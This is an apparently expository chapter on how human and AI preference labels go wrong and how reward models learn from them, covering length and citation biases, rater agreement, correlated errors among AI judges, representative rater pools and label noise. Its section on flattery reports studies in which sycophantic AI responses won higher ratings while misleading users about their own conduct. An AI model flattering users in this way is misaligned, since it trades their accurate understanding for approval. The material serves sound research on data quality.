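Real preference data rarely includes correct answers, so most studies measure which features of a response win votes. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes from people who put a question to two anonymous models with web search and chose the response they preferred. They estimated how much each feature added to the log-odds of winning. The coefficient for length was 0.334, which means that between two otherwise equal responses, one more unit on the study's normalized length scale would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 58%. For simple factual questions, the coefficient was 0.156.

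Voters also preferred responses with citations, whether or not the citations supported the claims next to them. In a sample of about 800 conversations, a language model checked each cited page against the adjacent claim. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. Irrelevant citations could mislead a whole panel at once, since few voters are likely to open the links. The study is correlational, though, and Miroyan and colleagues don't treat the winning response as the correct one.

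Researchers who judge answers to scientific questions appear to be less swayed by length than public raters. *SciArena* (2025) reports a length coefficient of 0.141 on its platform, where the raters are researchers, compared with 0.25 on Chatbot Arena, a similar site where anyone can compare two models. The researchers also clearly preferred citations that supported the text.

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons, judged by 102 researchers. When they controlled for how much unique content each response had and which models wrote the responses, the apparent preference for length disappeared. A response one standard deviation longer was 1.2 percentage points less likely to win, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Some of what looks like a length bias may therefore be a reasonable preference for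 responses that contain more.

An experiment can separate the two by changing one feature at a time. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite responses to make them longer, more list-like, more flattering, vaguer or heavier in jargon, while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated versions, with a correlation of −0.12 between the feature and their choices. So people don't seem to reward padding as such. But they may still treat length as a sign of thoroughness when they can't easily check the content, and checking is harder in a real conversation than with two near-identical texts.

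A confident tone is another plausible source of shared error, but none of these studies varied how certain a response sounded while holding its content fixed. The closest evidence concerns two other signs of authority, jargon and the irrelevant citations in Search Arena. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one response contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time in a sample of reward model training data. Technical questions might explain this small advantage.

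### Flattery and agreement

Favoring responses that agree with the user is harder to count as an error, because the user is sometimes right. Work from 2024 found that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites that result and suggests it may occur because raters who share the user's misconception see the agreeable response as correct.

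In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked whether the user's claim was valid before counting agreement as a fault. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from Chatbot Arena, the HH data and Community Alignment. A language model judged whether each claim a user made was valid and how far each response endorsed it. The gap in this table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

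| User's claim | Chatbot Arena | HH | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 points | +10.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 points | +14.5 points | +4.1 points |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 points | +3.4 points | −2.3 points |

Much of the preference for agreement appears where agreement is appropriate, which counts against the idea that raters simply like flattery. Chatbot Arena is the worrying case because its voters favored agreement most strongly on moral claims that the grader judged invalid. Their overall gap in favor of agreement also grew from 7.8 points when little was at stake to 16.3 when a lot was, whereas the gap in the HH data shrank as the stakes rose.

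All of these results depend on the grader. It agreed with the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 test items, but whether a moral claim is invalid is often debatable.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* points out that if raters' own beliefs drive the effect, it should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also votes. Chatbot Arena users vote on replies to their own prompts, while the HH instructions asked crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the requests. The gap between 23.4 and 3.4 points fits this explanation, though the two datasets also differ in their models, topics and users.

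In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic responses 0.375 points higher on the study's scale, with a standard error of 0.093. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship they had asked about. Preference labels from such people would reward the responses that misled them.

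Recruiting raters with opposing political views doesn't necessarily remove a bias toward responses that agree with the person asking. Raters on both sides of a debate can share this bias, and it then remains in the dataset even when their political leanings cancel out.

### How far AI raters err together

A developer might hope that models from different companies would at least make different mistakes. Researchers test this by giving several models comparisons with known answers and calculating how strongly their errors correlate. If n raters have an average error correlation of r, their effective number is

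n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

This is the number of independent raters whose average error rate would vary by chance as much as the actual group's does. In the worked example with misleading comparisons, the correlation is 0.30, so five raters count as 2.3 independent raters, and an unlimited number would count as 3.4. The formula doesn't give the accuracy of a majority vote, which also depends on how accurate the raters are and on which comparisons they get wrong.

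*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested panels on 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a benchmark that records the better response in each pair.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
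| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The strongest models made the fewest errors but shared more of them. GPT, Claude and Grok come from three different companies, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent raters would. Adding weaker models to the frontier models more than doubled the effective number of raters, but the mixed panel was still slightly less accurate than the three strongest models alone. Adding raters with less correlated errors does little to improve accuracy if those raters make many errors.

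GPT, Claude and Grok averaged 71% accuracy on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, while their majority vote was 68% accurate. The same thing happens in the worked example's misleading comparisons, where voting makes a shared mistake more likely. The sample is too small to be sure that voting reduced accuracy, but voting clearly didn't help much.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar pattern with nine somewhat older models from seven families. In the main test, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with about 94% in a simulation with independent errors. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected if their errors were independent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation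 between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

Weighting the models' votes hardly helped. The Dawid and Skene method lowered accuracy on that test to 70.7%, and weights based on measured accuracy raised it to 72.2%. On 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, both methods matched the plain majority vote at 92.7%, while the best single model got 95.5%. Picking that model in advance would require gold questions, but the model would be more accurate than the nine combined and cheaper to run.

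Kohli also estimates that panels of ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters on these language tasks, about twice the figure for the nine models. The human figure is probably too high, because the correct answer was defined as whatever most of 100 human raters had chosen, so a mistake that most people make counted as correct.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using about 100 trusted examples to check a panel for shared errors before relying on it. In their data, leaving out one group of models with similar errors would have corrected 104 of 319 wrong majority decisions on RewardBench, but it is easy to see which group to leave out only once the right answers are known. When they used trusted examples to choose a voting rule for new comparisons, the gain was only about 0.12 percentage points and might have been due to chance.

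### Removing raters who contradict themselves

Another idea is to drop raters who judge inconsistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many recorded votes don't express a real preference. They use two datasets that show how the same person judges similar material. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses on a 100-point scale, and one rater gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the user says hello and the model greets them back.

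For *PluriHarms* (2026), people recruited through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100, without seeing any responses. Ghafouri and colleagues analyzed ratings from 100 of these people. When two prompts made the same request in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

They used PluriHarms to test what happens when a developer removes the less consistent raters. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and the researchers kept a theme label only if all three models agreed. For each rater and theme with at least five rated prompts, they then calculated

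inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in a random group of prompts the rater had scored.

A low value means the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. The researchers split the raters at the median, repeatedly drew panels of five, and used a score of 50 as the threshold for a harmful vote.

According to the main text, removing the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. In the appendix, 17 prompts flipped when only consistent raters voted and 11 flipped when only inconsistent raters voted, both compared with panels drawn from all raters. These counts add up to 28, which would be 18.6% of a dataset of about 150 prompts. If the main text's figure comes from this sum, removing the inconsistent raters changed about 11% of the labels.

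The flips probably reflect more than random noise. Consistent raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher on average, so the two groups differ systematically, and a larger panel drawn from both wouldn't remove the difference. But PluriHarms has no correct labels to compare against. A flip shows that the choice of raters matters, but not whether the filter removed careless people or people with a more permissive view of harm.

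The filter may even remove some of the better raters. PluriHarms uses prompts chosen to span the range of harm, so prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. A rater who scores five prompts about drugs 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because their risks differ would look inconsistent, but a rater who gives all five a 90 because they mention drugs would not.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a rater can consistently apply an odd reading of the instructions, and they leave open whether filtering improves reward models. Repeating the same prompt would test carelessness better than comparing scores across a theme, but it wouldn't detect a shared error, because a rater can make the same mistake every time.

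## Raters who differ in values or in knowledge of the subject

Even careful raters may disagree, because they want different things from a model or because some of them know something the others don't. The reason is rarely clear from the votes alone, and a method of weighting or selecting raters that suits differences in values can work badly for differences in knowledge.

### Majority labels and vote shares

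Suppose 60% of a population prefers response A and 40% prefers response B, with neither side mistaken, and the raters are a random sample of that population. If the target is the response most people prefer, the correct label is A. If the target is the division of opinion, the labels are accurate when about 60% of them favor the majority's choice across many comparisons with the same split.

| Scheme | Labels that say A | Distance from the true 60% |
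|---|---|---|
| Random single rater | 60% | None on average |
| Random panel of five | 68.3% | 8.3 points |
| Majority of a very large panel | 100% | 40 points |

Labeling with a single random rater is therefore the least likely of the three schemes to find the majority's choice, but it gives the most accurate record of how opinion divides. As panels get larger, the minority's preferences appear in fewer of the labels.

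One vote per comparison is not enough to tell whether opinion divides the same way on every comparison. Randomly chosen raters will pick A 60% of the time if 60% of people prefer A on every comparison, but also if 90% prefer it on half the comparisons and 30% prefer it on the other half. A second random rater's vote on each comparison would distinguish the two cases, because the two raters would agree 52% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second.

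A developer who keeps every vote doesn't have to choose between these schemes, but needs many votes to measure a vote share accurately. With n random votes, the estimate of a share p is typically off by √(p(1 − p)/n). If the true split is 60–40, the typical error is 22 percentage points with five votes, 15 with ten and 5 with 100. Part of the Community Alignment data has ten votes per prompt, and a 6–4 result on such a prompt could easily come from an evenly divided public.

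Asking a few people how the public would vote may be cheaper than polling the public. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) defined their target as the fraction of users who prefer a response. To estimate it for 150 comparisons, they asked three raters how many people out of ten would choose each answer, then averaged the replies. This lets a rater report that most people would disagree with them. But three raters from similar backgrounds may misjudge the public in the same direction, and averaging their estimates wouldn't reveal the error.

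### Pools that don't match the population

Collecting more votes reduces sampling error but doesn't correct an unrepresentative pool, because random selection gives an equal chance to each rater in the pool, not to each person in the population. Suppose the population is half younger and half older people, and 80% of the younger people and 40% of the older people prefer A, so overall support is 60%. If four-fifths of the raters in the pool are younger, a randomly selected rater chooses A 72% of the time, and a larger sample only brings the estimate closer to 72%.

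Stratified selection means drawing a set number of raters from each group. With five younger and five older raters, the estimate is typically off by 14 points, compared with 15 for ten raters drawn at random from the whole population. The benefit is greater for small groups. If a group makes up 10% of the population, 59% of random five-person panels will include none of its members.

If the votes are already in, the developer can reweight them as survey researchers do, giving each vote a weight of

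population share of the rater's group / pool share of the rater's group.

In the example, a younger rater's vote counts 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and an older rater's counts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, which brings estimated support back to 60%. These weights don't depend on skill. They also make the estimate depend heavily on a few people. With eight younger raters and two older ones, the weighted estimate is typically off by 19 points, because two people represent half the population.

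Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested this correction on 3,000 tweets. They simulated two equally common types of rater, one more likely than the other to call a tweet offensive, and trained classifiers on pools in which that type was underrepresented. The more the two types differed, the less accurately the classifiers estimated how many people would object. Duplicating votes from the underrepresented type fixed this. Accuracy on whether a tweet was offensive hardly differed between the pools, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the problem. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, the correction didn't help across the full set of tweets, though it seemed to help on those that raters disagreed about most.

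The developer also has to decide which groups matter. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), who work for Prolific, used the platform to recruit 23,404 people in the United States and Britain for *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. The participants came from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics, and the results were adjusted to census data. Each participant talked to two anonymous models at once and picked the better one. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons over 55. A pool balanced by ethnicity but made up mostly of young people would have missed most of these age differences.

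Even a representative sample of raters can't express a preference for a kind of response they never see. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide differences in the values they preferred in responses. But when the researchers drew four responses from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that leaned toward traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses that represent diverse values raised this to 60%. Without such variety, raters with traditional views have to choose between responses they don't much like, and their votes look like everyone else's.

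### Answering in proportion to opinion

A model trained on labels that record a 60–40 division may not reflect that division. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that when support for two responses is almost tied, a model trained purely to maximize reward always gives the slightly more popular one. They propose *population-proportional alignment*, in which the probability that a model gives a response should track the share of people who rank it first.

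The simplest way to do this would be to pick a random person each time and give that person's favorite response. Social choice theorists call this random dictatorship, and it resembles the random single rater scheme. With more than two responses, though, votes on pairs don't reveal everyone's favorite. Suppose half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. The votes on every pair split 50–50, and nobody's favorite is B. If the rankings are instead B, A, C and C, A, B, the votes on every pair still split 50–50, but nobody's favorite is A.

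Kim and colleagues instead use an upper limit on the share of people who rank each response first. For each response, they find the rival it does worst against and calculate u, the share of people who prefer the response to that rival. At most u can rank the response first, because anyone who does must prefer it to every rival. The model then gives each response with probability u divided by the sum of all the u values. With two responses, these probabilities exactly match the shares of people who prefer each one, such as 60% and 40%. In the three-way example, each response gets a probability of one third, whichever set of rankings is the real one.

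A proof shows that no method can guarantee both proportionality and the choice of a response that beats every other by majority vote. An adjustable setting controls the balance between the two. On a task with 20 movies and rankings from 1,297 people, standard training produced recommendations that people preferred to a randomly chosen movie 77.8% of the time, but it gave some groups' favorites no chance of being recommended. With the most proportional setting, people preferred the recommendation only 59.9% of the time, but every movie's probability of being recommended was at least 0.49 times the share of people who ranked it first.

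The results were weaker with a small language model. When 1,000 simulated people answered questions about favorite colors, the most proportional setting gave at least one color only 9% of the probability it was due. Its win rate against the original model was 61.6%, compared with 85.7% for DPO. On ordinary prompts where simulated users wanted different levels of expertise, that setting was barely more proportional than DPO.

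Users may not want proportional answers. If 60% of users want A, 40% want B, and the model can't tell who is asking, always answering A satisfies 60% of them. Answering A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time satisfies only 52%, because the model often gives A to users who want B and B to users who want A. Proportional answers therefore need a justification other than average satisfaction, such as not shutting out the same 40% every time. Nothing justifies them for questions of fact, because if one rater in ten prefers the wrong painkiller dose, a proportional model would give the wrong dose to one user in ten.

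### When only a few raters know

Suppose that one response contains a slur that 10% of raters recognize. Those raters choose the correct response 95% of the time. The rest find the response with the slur a little more appealing and are right 40% of the time. A randomly chosen rater is right with probability 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 45.5%. The majority vote of a random panel of five from a large pool is right 41.6% of the time, and that of a panel of 101 about 18%, because a larger panel is more likely to choose the response that the pool favors, which here is the wrong one.

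Guaranteeing that every panel includes someone who knows the word is not enough to ensure an accurate label. In a panel of five with equal votes, if only one member knows the word, the other four can outvote that person.

| Raters who know the slur | Label accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.7% |
| One | 50.8% |
| Two | 74.1% |
| Three | 94.5% |

If informed raters hold one seat out of five, they have twice their share of the pool, but the label is still little better than a coin toss. An informed rater deciding alone is right 95% of the time. Proportional representation is a good way to measure opinion, but when the label depends on a fact that few people know, the panel needs a majority of informed raters or a rule that gives them more weight.

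The developer first has to find the informed raters, and scoring raters by agreement with the majority again ranks them below the others. Suppose a fifth of the work involves slurs like this one, and everyone is right 80% of the time on the rest. In a large pool, the informed raters would agree with the majority 65% of the time and the others 76%, although their true accuracies are 83% and 72%. Log-odds weights based on agreement would give each informed rater 0.62 and each of the others 1.15. Dropping everyone whose agreement was below 70% would remove all the informed raters and none of the others.

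*CROWDLAB* (2022), which presents a method for combining votes, makes the related criticism that agreement scores ignore how confident the developer should be in each majority label. The pool splits about 55–45 on the slur comparisons, so a method that penalized dissent less on close votes would do the informed raters less harm, but it wouldn't identify them as better.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) tested this kind of failure in *NUTMEG*, using simulations with 150 raters, a fifth of them from a minority group, and five votes on each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed on more items, majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method and three related methods all got more of the minority's labels wrong. The paper's own method, also called NUTMEG, assumes that each group has its own correct answer and scores raters against their own group. Its estimates of how often raters answered carefully correlated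 at 0.81 with the true rates, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a widely used method that assumes one answer for everyone.

NUTMEG requires data on which group each rater belongs to, and votes from each group. When the minority was 30% of raters, five votes per item were enough to recover 92% of its labels. When it was 10%, more than 15 would have been needed for the same accuracy. On real data, training on NUTMEG's labels made classifiers better at predicting each group's judgments of politeness but not of offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues suspect that judgments of offensiveness differed more between individuals than between groups. NUTMEG also can't determine which group is right about a fact. For the slur, it would return one answer for the raters who know the word and another for everyone else, and the developer would still have to decide which to use.

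### Group differences in practice

Researchers often recruit members of a targeted group as raters, on the theory that they recognize harm outsiders miss. Some evidence fits this theory. In *STAR* (2024), a study of attempts to make language models break their rules, raters from the targeted group judged that the model had produced hate speech or discriminatory stereotypes in 45% of cases, compared with 30% for other raters.

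The largest recent dataset on this question, *ModelCitizens* (2025), shows more errors in the opposite direction. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues had 828 Americans judge 6,822 machine-written posts about eight groups. Each post received three votes from members of the group and three from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts, more often because outsiders saw harm where members didn't. But on posts about Asians, outsiders were more likely to miss harm.

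Chance must account for some of that 27.5%. If 80% of a group would give the same answer on each post, two panels of three from that group would reach different majorities on 19% of posts. But members' ratings also differed systematically from outsiders'. Suvarna and colleagues treat the members' judgment as correct, and a model they trained on it beat one of OpenAI's by 5.5% on held-out posts. Members' votes also supplied the test answers, so this result shows that a model can learn the members' view but doesn't show that the view is more accurate.

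A small difference between raters from two broad groups can still change which items a panel flags. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited 637 raters evenly from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to judge 1,000 AI-generated images with their prompts. A Black rater gave a higher harm score than a White rater with probability 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.55 for women compared with men, and 0.503 for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. The researchers then simulated panels of five. Of the 450 images about bias, panels of Black, Latino or South Asian raters each flagged 24 to 28 that panels of everyone else would probably pass. That is about 6%, but the images were chosen because earlier raters had disagreed about them, so the share in ordinary data is likely lower.

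Other studies found little or no difference between demographic groups. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found only a mild tendency, in some groups, for people to see more hate in posts about their own group. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose between two courses of action in everyday scenarios, and their choices were consistent across all the demographic groups recorded.

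Very few of these studies have a correct answer to check raters against. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had one, because they asked 123 people which emotions they had expressed in 729 of their own social media posts. Raters who shared the author's age group, gender and race scored 0.32 on F1, a measure that combines how many of the author's emotions a rater found with how many of the rater's guesses were right. Raters who differed on at least two of the three scored slightly lower, at 0.28. Five language models averaged 0.40, higher than either group.

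Group membership is therefore a rough substitute for knowledge. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), on slurs that communities have reclaimed, argues that dividing raters into members and outsiders hides disagreement among members. If seven in ten members of a group know the slur in the example and the other three do no better than outsiders, a randomly chosen member is right 78.5% of the time. Asking raters what the word means would identify those who are right 95% of the time, whether or not they belong to the group.

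### Is weighting by skill a bias under another name?

The objection to giving some raters more weight is that whoever decides which raters have good judgment may simply reward people who think alike. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) responds to this objection for Community Notes, the system in which users of X rate notes that add context to posts. It argues that rating notes is a way of pooling information rather than an election, and that weighting people by demonstrated accuracy is standard practice when pooling information. The method first estimates how much of each rating reflects ideology, then gives more weight to raters whose ratings, with that part removed, track how helpful a note is to people across the political spectrum.

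This should protect raters who disagree for ideological reasons, but it may protect experts less. A rater who spots a flaw that most people miss gains weight only once later ratings prove them right. That may happen on a social network as information spreads. Preference datasets usually collect votes only once, so a pharmacist who rejects a wrong dose would not gain weight this way.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on where the scores come from. In the painkiller example, the gold answers come from a pharmacology reference, and a rater of any background can look up the dose, so it is hard to call extra weight for high-scoring raters a bias. In the example of the grieving user, if the developer's gold answers always favored the secular reply, religious raters who chose the comfort of faith would score close to zero, and log-odds weights would count their votes in reverse. The objection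 is right in that case, because the formula treats a difference in values as incompetence. A developer can check for this by comparing groups' scores on questions with independently verifiable answers. If a group scores poorly only where the gold answer is the developer's opinion, its low score isn't evidence of poor skill.

Defenders of weighting can reply that equal votes aren't neutral either. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how datasets handle disagreement, argues that majority voting on subjective questions silences minorities and then presents the result as fact. The size of the effect depends on who is in the pool. In the pool that is four-fifths young although half the population is old, if all the young raters prefer A and all the older ones prefer B, a random panel of five chooses A by majority vote 94% of the time.

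That reply shows that equal votes aren't automatically fair, but it doesn't justify weighting raters by skill when the labels are meant to measure opinion. In that case, the fix is to match the pool or the weights to the population. Some proposals don't separate weighting for skill from weighting for representation. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) suggests higher quality scores for experts, and also for raters from minority groups on subjective tasks. A developer may have good reasons to give a minority more influence than its size would give it, but calling that influence "quality" obscures the fact that the developer is deciding whose views should count.

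### Different raters for different parts of a judgment

No single pool or weighting of raters suits a comparison that mixes facts, opinions and house style. Coyne advises judging each part separately and gives examples of which raters suit which question.

| Question | Who should judge | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Is the medication dose right? | People with relevant knowledge | The winner is usually enough |
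| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular music? | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views | The share of votes |
| Should the tone be excited or neutral? | People who judge as the developer would | The winner is usually enough |
| Should a model take a stance on who won the 2020 US election? | A random, representative panel | Open, with majority rule as the default |

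Quality checks also have to differ between questions of knowledge and questions of values. Agreement between raters is a reasonable sign of quality when they judge a dose. For judgments of offensiveness, Coyne advises against using agreement or the developer's own gold answers, because a good sample of a divided public should disagree.

Splitting the slur example into two questions would also help. A developer could first ask people familiar with the community whether the word is a slur, then show their answer to a representative sample and ask how acceptable the response is. The informed 10% would no longer need to outvote the other raters, and the public would no longer judge the response based on a misunderstanding of the word.

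Projects more often ask the same raters separate questions than assign different questions to different raters. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety benchmark for several countries and languages, has local raters judge safety and cultural appropriateness separately. Petrova and colleagues asked every participant for an overall winner and for verdicts on four separate qualities. Only 10% of overall verdicts were ties, compared with 65% for trust, ethics and safety. An ordinary conversation may give people little to judge safety by, so to get as many clear verdicts on safety as on the overall winner, a developer would need about two and a half times as many comparisons, or prompts that raise safety issues.

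Separate labels eventually have to be combined to train one model, and Coyne leaves open how much each part should count. If a correct dose and a friendly tone each earn one point, the two painkiller responses tie. Coyne notes that a single overall vote doesn't avoid this problem, since each rater then weighs dose against tone privately. He suggests treating the weighting as another question to assign, whether to the developer, people with relevant knowledge or a representative panel. Almost anyone would put the dose first in the painkiller example. Weighting is harder for a blunt answer that some readers find offensive and others find useful, and the choice of who sets the weights could decide its label.

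## What reward model training does to wrong and divided labels

A reward model learns from thousands of preference labels, so it doesn't simply copy their errors. It can end up more accurate than its labels if raters make independent mistakes. But when raters disagree because they want different things, it can give the top score to a response that most of them like less than another particular response.

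### How single votes add up

The loss that developers minimize when they train a reward model comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score r and assumes that

P(a rater prefers A to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

The chance that a response is preferred depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2.2 gives it a 90% chance.

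*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with the Bradley-Terry model's more traditional use in ranking chatbots. Chatbot Arena ranked 130 language models from more than 1.7 million votes, so each one took part in over 26,000 comparisons on average. A response in a preference dataset usually appears in just one comparison, which is far too few to estimate a separate score for every response. A reward model instead calculates scores from features of the text, so a vote on one comparison also affects the scores of similar responses.

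Suppose that in 1,000 comparisons one response gives the right drug dose and the other a wrong one, and that the reward model can detect this difference but no other. A different rater judges each comparison, with competence 0.7. About 700 labels favor the right dose and 300 the wrong one. The reward model has to use the same gap d for all of them, so training minimizes

−700 log σ(d) − 300 log σ(−d).

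The minimum is at σ(d) = 0.7, so d = log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. The reward model scores the right dose higher in all 1,000 comparisons, including the 300 with wrong labels. The result is in effect a majority vote of 1,000 raters, although no two of them judged the same comparison.

Independent errors shrink the reward gap but don't change which response scores higher. Suppose a share P of votes would favor response A without errors, and errors reverse a share e of all votes. A then receives e + (1 − 2e)P of the recorded votes, which is more than half whenever P is more than half and e is less than half. With P = 0.9 and e = 0.2, A's share falls from 90% to 74%, and the reward gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05.

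A smaller gap makes no difference to a developer who samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, because, as Sun and colleagues stress, that requires only the right order. The size of the gap does matter in reinforcement learning, which usually includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), this training ideally multiplies each response's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where r is the response's score and β sets how strongly training favors higher scores. If the right and wrong doses start out equally likely, a gap of 0.85 gives the right dose a probability of 70% with β = 1 and 98.6% with β = 5. A developer can therefore make up for small gaps by raising β, but this also magnifies the effect of any gap that favors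 the wrong response.

### More comparisons or more votes on each

Suppose a developer can afford 9,000 votes from raters who are each right 70% of the time. Collecting one vote on each of 9,000 comparisons gives labels that are 70% accurate, while taking the majority of three votes on each of 3,000 comparisons gives labels that are 78.4% accurate. The 9,000 less accurate labels are better for training if errors are independent and equally common across comparisons.

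To see why, count each label as +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. With n labels of accuracy p, the right answer has an expected lead of n(2p − 1), and chance typically moves the lead by roughly √n. Squaring the ratio of the two gives a rough measure of how much information the labels contain:

n(2p − 1)².

The single votes score 9,000 × 0.4² = 1,440 and the majority labels 3,000 × 0.568² = 968.

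The majority labels do worse than single-vote labels because they record a 2–1 vote and a 3–0 vote in the same way. Suppose the reward model has to learn 1,000 separate patterns, with nine votes bearing on each. Most labels are correct for 90.1% of the patterns if each vote is its own label, and for 88.0% if the votes are combined into three majority labels. Keeping all three votes on each comparison would avoid this loss, but the reward model would still train on only a third as many prompts.

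If new comparisons cost nothing, the same measure can rank schemes for the five-rater pool (two at 0.9 and three at 0.6).

| Scheme | Votes per comparison | Label accuracy | Information per 1,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong rater decides | 1 | 90.0% | 640 |
| Random single rater, labels weighted by skill | 1 | 72.0% | 280 |
| Random single rater | 1 | 72.0% | 194 |
| All five, log-odds weights | 5 | 92.7% | 146 |
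| Random panel of three | 3 | 81.5% | 133 |
| All five, equal votes | 5 | 87.7% | 114 |

Labels from single raters chosen at random are the least accurate in the table, but they are better for training than labels from any of the panels. Ignoring skill still loses a lot of information, because a strong rater's vote contains more than three times as much as a random rater's and 16 times as much as a weak rater's. If the strong raters don't have time to judge everything, the developer can keep the random votes and multiply each one's loss by a weight proportional to 2p − 1, where p is the competence of the rater who cast it. This raises the information from the same votes from 194 to 280.

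Collecting only one vote per comparison loses its advantage when comparisons are expensive to prepare. If raters are right 70% of the time, three votes per comparison become a better use of money once preparing a comparison costs about as much as one vote. Sampling two short chat responses costs much less than a vote. Liu and colleagues put the cost of a human-labeled comparison at $0.10 to $0.70, with raters spending between ten seconds and five minutes on each. But if each response takes an AI agent hours to produce, generating the pair could easily cost more than having someone judge it.

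Errors that cluster on certain content are a more serious problem. If raters are right only 30% of the time when the wrong dose appears in the friendlier response, the reward model learns a gap of −0.85 on those comparisons and scores the response with the wrong dose higher. Buying more votes from the same raters doesn't help, whether each comparison gets one vote or several, so the developer should spend the money on people who will check the dose. Even when raters are right 55% of the time, a thousand of their votes score only 10 on the measure above, compared with 640 for a thousand votes from a specialist who is right 90% of the time.

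Test sets need more accurate labels because every wrong label counts against a reward model that got the comparison right. If raters are each right 70% of the time and each label comes from a single vote, a perfect reward model scores 70% and one that is right 90% of the time scores 66%. If each label is the majority of three votes, they score 78.4% and 72.7%. Collecting more single-vote labels reduces the random error in the single-vote scores but leaves them below the models' true accuracy.

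A developer who only wants to know which of two reward models is better can still use a large test set with one vote per item, provided that errors in the labels are unrelated to errors in the models. That is doubtful when the same kind of raters label both the training data and the test set, because a reward model that has learned the raters' mistakes is marked correct when it repeats them.

### What happens when researchers add errors

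Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly flipped up to half of the labels in the HH data and trained two types of reward model on them, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The average score gap between responses halved when 16% of labels were flipped for the small model and 33% for the large one. The formula for random errors predicts that the gap will halve at about 19% for comparisons that split 90–10 and 25% for nearly even ones, so the small model was below the predicted range and the large model was above it.

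Accuracy was much less sensitive to flipped labels. Flipping 10% of labels lowered the small model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% flipped it was still above 61%. A developer who tracked accuracy alone might not notice the label errors. Yet flipping 10% of labels reversed the small model's preference on 11% of comparisons. Most of those reversals must have canceled out in the accuracy figure, which is more plausible because the HH test labels are themselves noisy.

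Flipping half the labels removed all their information about quality. Reward models trained on them still gave their top-scoring response a steadily higher score as the number of sampled responses grew from 2 to 64, but a reward model trained on the original labels rated those choices no better than random ones. The correlation between score and length also rose from 0.16 to 0.39, so the reward model seems to rely partly on length when the labels contain no information about quality.

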